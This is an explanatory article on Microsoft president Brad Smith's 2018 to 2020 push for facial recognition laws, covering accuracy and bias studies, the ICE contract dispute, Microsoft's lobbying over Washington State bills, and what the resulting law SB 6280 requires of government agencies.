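# Brad Smith's campaign for facial recognition regulation, 2018 to 2020

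## The rules Smith asked for in 2018

Between 2018 and 2020 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, campaigned for laws on facial recognition, which Microsoft sold. Facial recognition software compares the measured pattern of a face in an image with stored patterns to confirm or find out who the person is. Smith set out the rules he wanted in two blog posts and a speech in 2018. Microsoft then lobbied over bills in Washington State, where it has its headquarters, and in 2020 the state passed SB 6280, a law on the use of facial recognition by state and local agencies. Microsoft also limited its own sales during this period, and in June 2020 Smith said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it. Companies do not often ask for regulation of their own products, and people disagreed at the time about how to interpret the request.

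Smith was also Microsoft's chief legal officer. He joined the company in 1993, and by 2018 he ran a staff of more than 1,400 people in 55 countries who handled its legal and public affairs. These details come from the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018), the transcript of a talk he gave that December at the Washington think tank, which Microsoft helps to fund.

### How facial recognition works

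A facial recognition system turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a template. The earliest systems measured the positions of landmarks such as the corner of the mouth, while modern ones learn what to measure. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that developers show a neural network pairs of photographs and adjust it until two pictures of the same person score as similar and pictures of different people do not. Someone then has to choose a cutoff, the score above which the software reports a match. A higher cutoff gives fewer false positives (the software matches two different people) but more false negatives (it misses a true match).

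Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be through a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone unlocks. Identification is a one-to-many search for an unknown face in a gallery, or stored set of known faces. The gallery might hold mugshots, driving-licence photographs or pictures of people a shop has barred. Identification is harder because every extra face in the gallery is another chance of a false match. Accuracy also depends heavily on picture quality. The Federation of American Scientists cites one leading system that missed about one true match in 500 with mugshots, but about one in 30 when matching kiosk-camera pictures to visa photographs. Most of the argument over Smith's rules was about identification by police forces and shops.

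### Two troubles for Microsoft

Facial recognition caused Microsoft trouble twice in the first half of 2018. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++, could tell men from women. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm. The two existing photo collections the researchers examined consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers divided the portraits into darker and lighter groups. Microsoft's error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women, 6.0% for darker-skinned men, 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. The other two products each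 misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women.

Poor photographs do not seem to explain the gap. The South African portraits were consistent in pose and lighting, yet all of Microsoft's errors in that set were on darker-skinned women. But the study tested software that guesses a person's sex, not software that identifies people, which is a different task with different errors. Facial recognition software also has gaps. The Federation of American Scientists calculated from March 2025 figures in *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that the ten best systems had a false positive rate about 23 times higher, on average, for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans. Microsoft rebalanced its training data after the study and quickly improved its results on Black women.

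Microsoft also faced a protest by its staff. In January the company had published *Federal agencies continue to advance capabilities with Azure Government* (2018), a marketing post announcing that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had cleared Microsoft's cloud service for sensitive data. The post said the service could help ICE "accelerate facial recognition and identification". It spread on social media in June, while the government was separating migrant children from their parents at the southern border. An employee deleted the passage about ICE, and Microsoft restored it after questions from BuzzFeed News (*Microsoft Removed And Then Replaced A Reference To Working With ICE*).

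Employees then wrote an open letter asking the chief executive, Satya Nadella, to cancel the $19.4 million contract and refuse clients who violate international human rights law. The text appears in Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract*. *CEO Satya Nadella Says He’s Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018) reported that the letter had more than 100 signatures and that Nadella was keeping the contract.

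Smith answered in July in *Facial recognition technology*, a long post on Microsoft's blog. He wrote that the contract covered email, calendars, messaging and document management, and that ICE was not using it for facial recognition at all. This is compatible with the January post, which described what the cloud service could do, not what ICE had bought. But Smith's answer met only part of the complaint. Microsoft had told BuzzFeed News that its facial recognition services were available to ICE, and the letter objected to any technical support for the agency. According to Windows Central, leaked files show that ICE's data on Microsoft's servers grew from 400 terabytes in July 2025 to almost 1,400 in January 2026, but they don't show what the data are.

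### July: eight questions

The July post covered much more than ICE. Smith mainly argued that it was more sensible for an elected government to regulate technology companies than for unelected companies to decide which government uses of their products were acceptable, as some employees and campaigners wanted. He added that an agency that does something objectionable today may do something laudable tomorrow, so the principles should be in a law that outlasts any one administration.

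He also argued, on practical grounds, that if one or several companies stopped selling facial recognition to a government, it would keep buying from others. He compared the technology with cars, whose makers resisted regulation for decades before seat belts and air bags became common.

In July 2018, Smith wanted Congress to start by appointing a bipartisan expert commission, modelled on the one that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress had created 28 such commissions in the previous decade. For the law itself, he listed eight issues, all as questions, including whether there should be a minimum level of accuracy, whether shops should have to post a notice, and whether people should have legal rights when a system misidentifies them. He did not say which rules Microsoft would support.

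Neema Singh Guliani, legislative counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), responded in a statement published by the ACLU of Northern California. She agreed that the technology needed full debate, and in the meantime she wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on its use and companies to stop selling it to governments.

### December: proposals

On 6 December Smith spoke at Brookings and published a second post, Microsoft's *Facial recognition*. The time for study was over, he now said, and governments should start passing laws in 2019. The expert commission had dropped out. In its place came a set of proposals, along with six principles for Microsoft's own work. Set against the July list, they look like this:

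| Question in July | Proposal in December |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of police use, and limits on unaided matches as evidence? | Trained people review results before consequential decisions |
| Civilian oversight of national security use? | None |
| Measures against racial profiling and other violations of rights? | Users must obey existing discrimination law; a court order for ongoing surveillance |
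| Minimum accuracy? | No minimum; vendors must document their products and allow outside tests |
| Visible notice in shops? | Yes |
| Consent before a company collects images? | Entering after seeing a notice counts as consent |
| A right to know which photographs a company holds? | None |
| Legal rights for people whom a system misidentifies? | None |

Smith did not propose the kind of rule suggested by half of the questions he had raised. At Brookings, the moderator, Darrell West, asked him two of those questions: whether there should be a minimum level of accuracy, and what recourse a misidentified person should have. Smith said nothing about recourse. On accuracy, he wanted to see whether law and market incentives together could fix the problem in a couple of years, and to impose stricter requirements if they could not.

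Smith argued for acting at once to prevent what he called a "race to the bottom", a sharper version of his July point about rivals. Suppose a vendor turns down a police force because it fears for people's rights. The force buys from someone else, the surveillance happens anyway, and the careful vendor loses a sale. If this continues, the least careful vendors will win the market. Smith told the Brookings Institution audience that Microsoft had already turned down deals on such grounds. A law would set a minimum standard for every vendor, since even a company with very little sense of responsibility can be persuaded to obey the law.

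I find nothing wrong with this as an argument for having some law, but it is a much weaker argument for the law Smith asked for.

A moratorium would stop the race just as well as light rules would, because no vendor could undercut another. Smith's case for light rules therefore also depended on the claim that the technology does a lot of good. He gave examples, including a trial in which police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days.

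### Testing, and who gains from it

Smith proposed to reduce bias by giving the market better information about the products. Vendors would have to explain in plain terms what their products can and cannot do. Those selling over the internet would also have to offer an application programming interface so that outside testers could run their own photographs through the system and publish the results. Smith complained that some providers immediately rejected such tests. He named no company, but the description fits Amazon. When the ACLU reported that Amazon's system had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots, Amazon objected that the testers had used the default cutoff of 80% instead of the 99% it recommended for police work.

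Smith pointed out at Brookings that one state could open facial recognition products to testing for the whole country. Once a vendor has opened its product to testers in a state it cannot afford to leave, testers everywhere can use the results.

The rule also suited Microsoft. Two weeks earlier NIST had published a test of 127 algorithms from 39 developers (Smith said 45 companies). Microsoft had entered for the first time and come top in one of the two categories, according to Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018). Compulsory comparison would have publicized that lead and required little change from Microsoft, which already sold its face software through the kind of interface the rule called for. This is an inference about Microsoft's interest and doesn't establish Smith's motive. Smith himself said that people in Silicon Valley assumed Microsoft wanted regulation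 because it was behind, and that he told them it was ahead. But a leader can also benefit from regulation. The rule would, however, have exposed Microsoft to more audits like *Gender Shades*, and it would have given buyers useful information whichever company came first.

To address harm before the software improved, Smith proposed meaningful human review, in which a trained person with the authority to change a decision would check any result that might injure someone or affect their rights, freedom or privacy. Later evidence suggests this safeguard is weaker than it sounded. The Federation of American Scientists reports that people tend to fail on the same difficult faces as the software, and that adding human judgement sometimes lowers accuracy. At the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition against shoplifters until 2020, staff confronted and searched customers because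 of false alerts. Regulators found that the chain had not trained them properly, so the case counts against untrained review more than against Smith's version.

### Consent at the shop door

Shops that identify customers would have to put up a conspicuous notice, and anyone who then walked in would count as having consented. Smith wrote that people could "vote with their feet". ACLU of Washington's *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018), published five days later, gave the counterexample of a person with little money or limited mobility whose only neighbourhood grocery store uses the system. The problem grows as more shops scan faces. Most people can go elsewhere if one shop in ten does it, but if every shop does, the notice only informs them. Microsoft was among the companies helping shops to adopt the technology.

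The Future of Privacy Forum's *Calls for Regulation on Facial Recognition Technology* welcomed Smith's post but asked for a stricter rule than he did, requiring express consent before a company enrols anyone in a facial recognition database. Smith had already acknowledged that consumer groups would want more and that European law required it, but replied that the United States might take one quick step and learn from it before deciding on others. He told a questioner at Brookings that he would rather start with a few small carts than one big one. This is a reasonable way to get a law passed, but it assumes that legislators will come back for the next step after shops have already bought the cameras.

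### Faces and phones

The strictest proposal would require police to get a court order for ongoing surveillance, which means using facial recognition to follow a particular person through public places over time. Police could act without an order in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury. Smith thought the order should require probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, with narrow exceptions such as the search for a missing person.

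He relied here on *Carpenter v. United States*, which the Supreme Court had decided that June. The FBI had obtained records from a suspect's wireless carriers showing which cell sites his phone had used, and so where he had been. The government argued that the suspect had given up his privacy by sharing his location with the carriers.

A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court, according to the syllabus on FindLaw, held that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, for which police generally need a warrant. Smith said that our faces deserve the same protection as our phones. If a record of someone's movements is private when it comes from a phone, it is hard to see why the same record should be open to the police when it comes from cameras. The opinion gives his argument some support, because the Court's reasoning, in the extract at the National Constitution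 Center, applies whether the government uses its own surveillance technology or a carrier's.

The analogy applies only where there is a record of someone's movements. Police create no such record when they compare one picture of a suspect with a gallery of mugshots, and Smith's rule did not cover that kind of search. The rule also did not cover cameras that scan everyone who passes. Smith had warned that a government might follow "everyone everywhere", but his text restricted only the surveillance of "specified individuals". The ACLU of Washington thought this was the most dangerous gap in the plan, because a city could build a general system without suspecting anybody. It also distrusted the emergency exception, arguing that police had often ignored similar provisions after 2001.

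### The ACLU of Washington's reply

The organisation's deeper objection was that Smith assumed facial recognition would spread and asked how to make it less harmful, when the public should first decide whether to have it at all. It also argued that even a faultless system would endanger Black people and immigrants, because police would use it on the communities they already watched most. Outside testing would not prevent this, and Smith himself had conceded in July that the issues went well beyond bias.

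The ACLU of Washington asked Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments and to support a federal moratorium. Dozens of police agencies in Washington State already had access to some form of it, and the group doubted that a real debate was possible while that number kept growing. Smith wanted to act quickly for much the same reason. He had said that the technology was only beginning to spread and would be far harder to contain in five years.

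Smith told the Brookings Institution audience that any law passed in the first half of 2019 would probably come from a state or city rather than Congress, and that Microsoft was already working with legislators on the wording.

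## Microsoft's lobbying over the Washington State bills

In January 2019 Washington's legislature took up two very different plans for facial recognition. Microsoft lobbied against one and backed the other, the Washington Privacy Act (SB 5376), sponsored by Senator Reuven Carlyle, a Seattle Democrat. Most of the bill gave people rights over the data companies hold about them, such as the right to correct or delete it. Its facial recognition rules were close to those Smith had proposed in December, including meaningful human review and a court order for ongoing surveillance. Companies faced penalties of up to $7,500 per violation, but individuals could not sue. Julie Brill of Microsoft spoke for the bill at its first hearing, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5376* (2019).

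The other plan, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1654* (2019), was a moratorium. Under the bill, state and local agencies could not obtain or use facial recognition until three conditions were met. The attorney general had to certify that independent testers had examined the five most widely used systems and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. A fifteen-member task force from communities with a history of being surveilled had to report on the likely consequences. The legislature then had to pass a law with suitable restrictions.

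The first condition was harder to meet than it sounds. If a test uses enough photographs, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain it, and would keep the moratorium in place. The gaps NIST measured in 2025 were far from trivial, so the moratorium would probably still be in force.

Biometric Update's *Dueling Washington State facial recognition bills spark regulation debate* reported, citing Wired, that the ACLU had drafted HB 1654 and that Microsoft was lobbying against it. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1654* (2019) lists Natasha Crampton of Microsoft under "other", neither for nor against. But the general objection in the summary, that the bill would block many good uses of the technology, such as reuniting missing children with their families, is almost certainly hers, because the only other witness in that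 category came from the state's Department of Licensing.

Like Microsoft, the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs opposed the bill, and the Department of Licensing warned that it would have to stop issuing enhanced driving licences, for which federal rules require facial recognition. On 22 February all nine members of the House technology committee voted to replace the moratorium with a duty to follow existing state rules on biometric data. Six days later the appropriations committee deleted that duty too, leaving a single rule that police could not treat a match as their only grounds for probable cause. The bill never got out of the House Rules Committee, as LegiScan's *WA HB1654* shows.

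### The argument over a ban

In January 2019 more than 85 organisations asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google not to sell facial recognition to any government. The ACLU's *Pressure Mounts on Amazon, Microsoft, and Google Against Selling Facial Recognition* reports that the organisations found Microsoft's own safeguards "wholly inadequate".

They also argued that facial recognition could do harm even if it made no mistakes. A government with such a system can list everyone who went to a protest or a mosque, and people who know this may stay at home. Supporters of HB 1654 told the House committee that even an unbiased system would change how people behave in public. On this view, greater accuracy can make matters worse because it makes surveillance more effective. The ACLU of Washington still wanted the affected communities to decide first whether to have the technology at all. It also feared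 that weak rules would make the technology seem legitimate and help it spread.

Smith replied that "government use" includes many uses that are nothing like watching a crowd. He said he did not understand why companies should refuse to license the technology to any agency for any purpose. He said a sweeping ban risked "being cruel in its humanitarian effect", a remark that Zee Business' *Stopping facial recognition tech will be cruel* relayed from Business Insider. Besides the missing children in New Delhi, he pointed to researchers who had used the software to diagnose a rare genetic disease in Africans, Asians and Latin Americans.

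Smith made the same case a year later, when the European Commission was considering a moratorium of up to five years on facial recognition in public areas. He said governments should use "a scalpel instead of a meat cleaver" if there was a reasonable alternative to a ban, and that the only way to make technology better is to use it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, was more open to a moratorium and suggested there might be a waiting period, according to The Japan Times. A pause would have cost Google less than Microsoft, since Google's cloud business was not offering general-purpose facial recognition at the time.

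Smith was right that HB 1654 was blunt, as the trouble over driving licences showed. But legislators can write exceptions into a moratorium, and a second moratorium bill in 2020 did exempt the Department of Licensing. His point about improving the technology through use is weaker, because people have to bear its mistakes in the meantime. Critics told a House committee in 2020 that the communities already at most risk would bear them, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020). The narrower rules Smith preferred would also have to address the problem. He said he wanted rules that would prevent mass surveillance, but his December proposals had left out the general scanning of crowds.

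### How SB 5376 failed

The Senate passed SB 5376 by 46 votes to 1 on 6 March 2019 (MyNorthwest, *Washington Privacy Act overwhelmingly passed by state Senate*, 2019). According to GeekWire (2019), Smith thought the bill would become the worldwide standard in practice because it would bind both Microsoft and Amazon.

The House technology committee then rewrote the bill. Before using facial recognition, companies would have to verify through independent testing that its accuracy did not vary at all by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender or age. This was much the same test as in HB 1654, now applied to business. Companies would also need a person's consent before collecting facial data, and could not use the technology for decisions with legal effects. The committee also removed the ban on private lawsuits.

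Ryan Harkins of Microsoft testified in favour of the bill in March, on the side that praised the Senate's text and objected to the committee's planned changes. In April, when the rewritten bill reached the appropriations committee, his colleague Irene Plenefisch testified against it. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report 2SSB 5376* (2019) records both appearances. WIRED's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State* (2020) describes this as Microsoft opposing the House version of a bill it had helped to draft, and gives the accuracy requirement as the reason. Microsoft's complaint about that requirement was fair, because a rule that allows no variation at all is close to a ban.

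On 9 April the appropriations committee replaced the bill's whole text with a statement of good intentions. This kept it alive while a small group looked for wording that both chambers could accept. The best account of what followed is Cornfield's newspaper column, *Seeking compromise on data privacy, Dems found controversy* (2019). Democratic leaders invited Microsoft, Amazon, Comcast and the state's main business association to meet seven legislators in private. They met five times in three days. The leaders did not invite the consumer, civil rights and police organisations that had opposed the bill, or any Senate Republican.

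Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington said the companies were seizing a chance to regulate their own business as loosely as possible. Carlyle replied that he had consulted activists and consumers for months and was still meeting the ACLU, according to Biometric Update's *Advocacy groups slam closed-door negotiations with big tech*. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the critics were absent when the group drafted the text. The talks were not very secret, though, since Representative Zack Hudgins, who chaired the House technology committee and took part, sent the drafts to people outside the group.

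The bill the companies wanted failed when the House let its deadline of 17 April pass without a vote. Senator Guy Palumbo, a co-sponsor, blamed people who held out for a perfect bill. But according to Cornfield, many House members of both parties thought that the bill's protections were too weak and that businesses could break the rules without serious punishment. Many House Democrats found facial recognition unacceptable.

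### Two Microsoft employees at a hearing

In 2020 the senators addressed facial recognition in two bills. SB 6281 revived the Washington Privacy Act and included rules for companies that use facial recognition. SB 6280 covered government agencies' use of the technology. Its main sponsor, Democratic Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked as a program manager at Microsoft.

The Senate technology committee heard SB 6280 on 15 January. Only two people testified in favour, and both worked for Microsoft: Nguyen and Harkins, the company's senior director of public policy. The opponents were the ACLU of Washington, two speakers from the University of Washington's law school, the police chiefs' association and Motorola, which also sells facial recognition. Nguyen sat on the committee, and eight days later he signed its recommendation to pass the bill, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate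 Bill Report SB 6280* (2020).

Nguyen told WIRED that his interest came from worry about misuse of the technology and had nothing to do with his day job. Washington's legislators work part-time, and he said that with three children and a mortgage he needed the other salary. He pointed out that the bill would need many votes besides his own and that it put more oversight on the tech industry. His record gives him some support, since a year earlier he had co-sponsored the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5528* (2019), the Senate version of the moratorium that Microsoft opposed. But he then moved from a position his employer disliked to one it liked, and the reason for the change is not clear.

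Microsoft declined to discuss the bills before WIRED published its article. Brill then sent a statement praising the broader privacy bill. The part WIRED quoted does not mention Nguyen's job.

OneZero's *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington’s Facial Recognition Law* claimed more than its evidence showed. The evidence was that Nguyen worked for Microsoft and sponsored the bill, but a bill's sponsor may not have written it, and the House later changed the text considerably. The wording is better evidence of Microsoft's influence, because WIRED found that the facial recognition rules in the two bills mostly matched Smith's 2018 suggestions.

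### The rival bills in the House

House members proposed a different approach. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2761* (2020), which Hudgins sponsored, would bar a police force from buying or using facial recognition unless its city or county council heard from the public and then explicitly approved that particular technology for a particular purpose. State police agencies would need approval from the legislature. The bill contained no accuracy standard or statewide ban, but it let each community decide whether its police should have the technology, which was a large part of what the ACLU of Washington wanted.

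Representative Debra Entenman's HB 2856 proposed a new moratorium, which would have barred agencies, shops, restaurants and other places open to the public from using facial recognition until July 2023. All nine members of the House technology committee, including the Republicans, supported it, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 2856* (2020). Eight of them had voted a year earlier to remove the moratorium from HB 1654. Microsoft did not testify. Motorola, the police chiefs' association, the body-camera maker Axon and the state business association spoke against the bill. It died after going to the Rules Committee in February, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*.

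### One bill passes and one fails

SB 6280 passed the Senate by 30 votes to 18, and the House then made it much stricter. The House version required agencies to get a council's approval before going ahead with their plans, which was the central idea of HB 2761. It also let people sue over violations by agencies and added rules for private companies, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation. Microsoft had testified for the bill before these changes, but at the appropriations hearing that followed them, it spoke neither for nor against the bill. The House passed this version by 63 votes to 33.

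The Senate refused it, and members of both chambers met in a conference committee. The Senate also rejected the committee's first report. The Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) gives the final votes as 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate. Both votes took place on 12 March, the last day of the session, according to the Washington State House Democrats' *House and Senate reach agreement on facial recognition rules*. The compromise dropped council approval, the right to sue and the rules for private companies. Entenman, whose moratorium had failed, called it sensible.

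The ACLU of Washington still opposed the bill because it was too weak. The police chiefs' association opposed it for essentially the opposite reason, according to Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*. When Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March, Smith wrote that some people would say the law did too little and others that it went too far, and that this was "the definition of progress" (GeekWire, *Microsoft president calls Washington state's new facial recognition law significant breakthrough*). Complaints from both sides show that a law falls between their positions, but they are not evidence that it strikes the right balance.

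SB 6281 failed the same day. The Senate had passed it 46 to 1 and the House 56 to 41, according to Bryant's *Washington Privacy Act fails for second time*. The House wanted individuals to be able to sue companies that broke the law, while the Senate wanted only the attorney general to enforce it. *Tale of Two Acts* (2020), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, gives this as the main reason for the failure. The attorney general's office had itself supported private lawsuits at the January hearing. So Smith's proposals for shops, including the notice at the door, did not become law in Microsoft's home state. The Washington Privacy Act failed again in 2021, although Virginia enacted a variant, according to IAPP's *The Washington Privacy Act goes 0 for 3*.

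### Other states and the charge of capture

Legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota took up bills similar to SB 6280, with nearly identical wording on human review. Quartz reported that Microsoft lobbied for these too. California's bill, AB 2261, died in the Assembly's appropriations committee in June 2020.

Critics saw Microsoft's lobbying as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests. They argued that Microsoft supported mild rules to head off strict ones. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology told Quartz that companies could steer the debate by getting ahead of calls for bans. Microsoft's conduct fits this account quite well. In both years it supported bills that let agencies keep buying its product, and in 2019 it turned against a bill it had helped draft after the House made the terms stricter.

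Microsoft's motive is less certain, because the bills it backed also contained rules that other vendors disliked. Motorola thought the warrant requirement in SB 6280 too onerous, and Axon worried that outside testing could expose trade secrets. ETCentric's *Microsoft Advocates For Washington State AI Regulation Bill* reports that Smith had made outside testing a key part of the 2019 bill and compared companies that resisted it to a car maker objecting to tests of its airbags. A company that cared only about avoiding regulation would have had little reason to push for outside testing, though testing suited Microsoft better than most of its rivals.

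Microsoft's lobbying is usually defended on the grounds that only a moderate bill could pass. There is some evidence for this. HB 1654 lost its moratorium in committee, HB 2856 never reached the floor, and the compromise on SB 6280 got only 27 votes in the Senate, where it needed 25. But the moderate privacy bills that Microsoft supported also failed two years running, because the House wanted stronger ones, and SB 6280 won ten more votes in the House in its strict form than as a compromise. The Senate was therefore the obstacle to a stricter law, and it is hard to know how far Microsoft's lobbying had shaped what senators would accept. Neither chamber held a floor vote on a moratorium.

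## What SB 6280 requires and how it has worked

SB 6280 took effect on 1 July 2021, fifteen months after the governor signed it. It applies to state and local agencies in Washington, including the police, but not to private companies. Most of the law, published by the Washington State Legislature as *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, covers what an agency must do before it starts using a system.

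### Before a system goes live

An agency that wants to use facial recognition must first file a notice of intent stating its purpose. A city police force files with the city council, a port with its commission, and a state agency with the state's Technology Services Board. These bodies have no vote on the notice because the March 2020 compromise dropped the House's requirement for approval.

The agency then writes an accountability report. It must name the product and version and describe what the product can do, including capabilities the agency does not plan to use. It must also state which decisions the software will support, how long the agency will keep the data, who else will see them, and how the system might affect civil rights. Finally, it must give the rate of false matches and explain how the agency will address any independently measured error rate above 1%. This is the closest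 the law comes to an accuracy standard, and an agency could still buy a product with a 5% error rate if it explained how it would address the errors.

Before finishing the report, the agency must take public comments, hold at least three community meetings and consider the issues people raise. It must publish the final version at least 90 days before putting the system into use, and update it every two years. It must consult the public again before using the system for a new purpose.

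An early version of the bill would also have required agencies to publish an annual report listing complaints and any violations of their own rules, and to hold public meetings to discuss it, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Bill establishing facial recognition regulations receives a hearing* (2020). The final law only requires agencies to keep records good enough for an audit, without specifying who should carry one out. The public therefore learns much more about what an agency plans to do than about what it did.

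Some duties apply only when the software helps to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for instance on housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. In those cases the agency must first test the system in the conditions where it will operate, and follow all the developer's guidance, so a police force using Amazon's product would presumably have had to apply the 99% cutoff that Amazon recommended. Everyone who operates a system or handles its personal data needs periodic training, whatever the system is for.

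Decisions with such effects must also be subject to meaningful human review. Smith had proposed in 2018 that the review come before the final decision. The law does not specify when it must happen and allows "review or oversight", so an agency might argue that it is enough for a supervisor to hear complaints afterwards. The ACLU of Washington objected that agencies could use the software to deny people food, water or housing as long as somebody reviewed the decision, and that reviewers tend to defer to computers. The clause only lists the decisions that need a reviewer, so it does not itself authorise such denials, but nothing in the chapter forbids them.

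### What vendors must do

An agency must require its vendor to disclose any complaints or reports of bias. The vendor must also provide an application programming interface, or another technical means it chooses, that lets independent testers check whether accuracy differs by race, skin tone, ethnicity, gender, age or disability. If a test finds "material unfair performance differences", the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them. The tester must share enough of the method and data for the vendor to reproduce the result.

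Smith cared most about the testing requirement, which is fairly weak. The law does not define "material" or "unfair", whereas under HB 1654 any statistically significant gap in accuracy would have kept the moratorium in place. An agency may keep using the product while the vendor carries out its plan, and even if the plan fails. Vendors do not have to reveal proprietary data, which partly addresses Axon's worry about trade secrets. Smith had wanted testers to be free to publish their results, but the law does not mention publication.

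### When police need a warrant

Suppose a detective has a still of a burglar from a shop's camera and searches the county's booking photographs for a match. She does not need a warrant, because the search is not live and the law's definition of ongoing surveillance excludes a single recognition if nobody then tries to track the person.

To find out where the burglar went, she might have the software look for his face in last week's recordings from a dozen street cameras. That would be tracking a particular person through public places over time. The law treats archived footage like live footage for this kind of tracking, so she would need a warrant unless there were exigent circumstances, meaning an emergency that leaves no time to get one. Of her possible searches, this is the most like the one in *Carpenter*, where the FBI used phone records to reconstruct a suspect's movements.

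Or she might identify the burglar, add him to a watch list of wanted people, and have the software check everyone who passes a camera at a railway station. This is real-time identification, and it needs a warrant even if the system alerts only once and nobody follows the man. The *Washington Facial Recognition Law FAQ* from the Security Industry Association, a trade group, supports this reading, but says only that the law "appears" to disallow a single live recognition.

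Some early accounts misstated the warrant rule. GeekWire reported that police needed a warrant before using the software in investigations unless there was an emergency. The Washington Senate Democrats announced that the law limited the technology to gathering evidence of a "serious criminal offense" under a search warrant. That phrase is not in the final law, but the Washington State Legislature's *SSB 6280*, an earlier version of the bill, defined it, so the announcement probably described that version. The mistake matters because searching a still image against a gallery is an ordinary investigative use of facial recognition, and the warrant rule does not cover it.

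The scope of the warrant requirement is also uncertain. The law does not define "real-time or near real-time", so a court would have to decide whether a detective needs a warrant to photograph a man in the street and search for his face ten minutes later. The law defines identification as matching a face to someone whose identity the agency knows, so that part of the requirement might not cover a live watch list of unnamed suspects.

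The rule on persistent tracking might still apply. Tracking here means following a face without knowing whose it is, as a transit agency might do to measure how long passengers wait on a platform. It becomes persistent, and the warrant rule applies, once the agency keeps the facial template for more than 48 hours or links the data to anything that could reveal who the person is.

SB 6280 requires a warrant for a live search of a crowd for known people. It also bars agencies from using facial recognition on people because of their religion, their politics or their attendance at a lawful event, and from using it to create a record of how anyone exercises First Amendment rights. The ACLU of Washington therefore went too far when it said that agencies could scan whole crowds at football stadiums and places of worship "without any restrictions". But police could search a recording of the crowd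 the next day for people in their gallery, without a warrant, if they had a reason other than the prohibited ones and did not track anyone. This is a large gap, because an outsider would find it hard to check the reason.

### Matches as evidence

Police may not use a facial recognition match as their only grounds for probable cause. They can combine it with other evidence, which the law does not require to be independent of the match. If the software matches a man's face and a witness then picks his photograph from a line-up, the police have two pieces of evidence, even though his photograph was in the line-up only because of the match. Police also may not search with a sketch, or substantively alter an image in ways the vendor did not intend.

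Agencies must tell defendants in good time before trial that they used facial recognition on them. Smith welcomed this because it lets a defendant challenge a flawed or unlawful search. The requirement helps less than it might because most criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and the law does not require disclosure before the plea.

### How the law compares with Smith's proposals

| Smith's proposal in December 2018 | SB 6280 |
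|---|---|
| Vendors explain what their products can and cannot do | The agency explains this in its accountability report |
| Vendors allow outside tests | Yes, for products that agencies deploy; adds a 90-day plan to reduce unfair differences |
| Trained people review results before consequential decisions | Yes, for agencies, but the law does not say when |
| Users must obey existing discrimination law | Explicit bans on using the technology on people because of race, religion, politics and other characteristics |
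| Court order for ongoing surveillance | Yes; also covers real-time identification and persistent tracking |
| Exception for emergencies threatening death or serious injury | Wider exception for any exigent circumstances |
| Narrow exceptions, such as searches for missing people | Court order on a lower standard to find a missing person or identify a dead one |
| Notice in shops | None |
| Entering after seeing a notice counts as consent | None |

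For government agencies, the law is mostly stricter than Smith had asked for. His proposals did not include the accountability report, the community meetings, the duty to tell defendants or the limit on using a match as evidence. His plan also restricted only the surveillance of specified individuals, a gap that the ACLU of Washington had found and that the law partly closes by covering real-time identification. The emergency exception is looser, because courts have accepted the risk that a suspect will escape or destroy evidence as an exigent circumstance, even when nobody is in danger. In *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*, which Microsoft published on the day of the signing, Smith called exigent circumstances a high threshold under state law.

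SB 6280 includes none of Smith's proposals for private business. Two other state laws partly cover private business, according to *The good, the bad, and the regulated*, a set of slides from Washington State's privacy office. One of them, Chapter 19.375, requires companies to give notice and get some form of consent before they enrol biometric identifiers, but it excludes data generated from photographs and video and exempts enrolment for a security purpose from both requirements.

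The My Health My Data Act covers facial images from which software could extract a template. It requires opt-in consent and lets people sue. These terms are much stricter than the notice at the shop door that Smith proposed, but the act is about health data, and it is unclear how far it applies to a shop's security cameras. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) called the technology "virtually unregulated" in Washington's businesses and described a building in downtown Spokane that scans the face of everyone who walks in.

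### The signing and the veto

When Inslee signed the bill on 31 March 2020, he vetoed section 10, which would have created a task force to study accuracy, possible abuses and the adequacy of state law, and to report by 30 September 2021. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6280* (2020) reserved eight of the 21 seats for organisations representing communities with a history of being surveilled. The other members would have been four legislators, two people from police or other agencies, two from vendors, two from consumer groups, two researchers and one person from a company that uses the technology on its premises.

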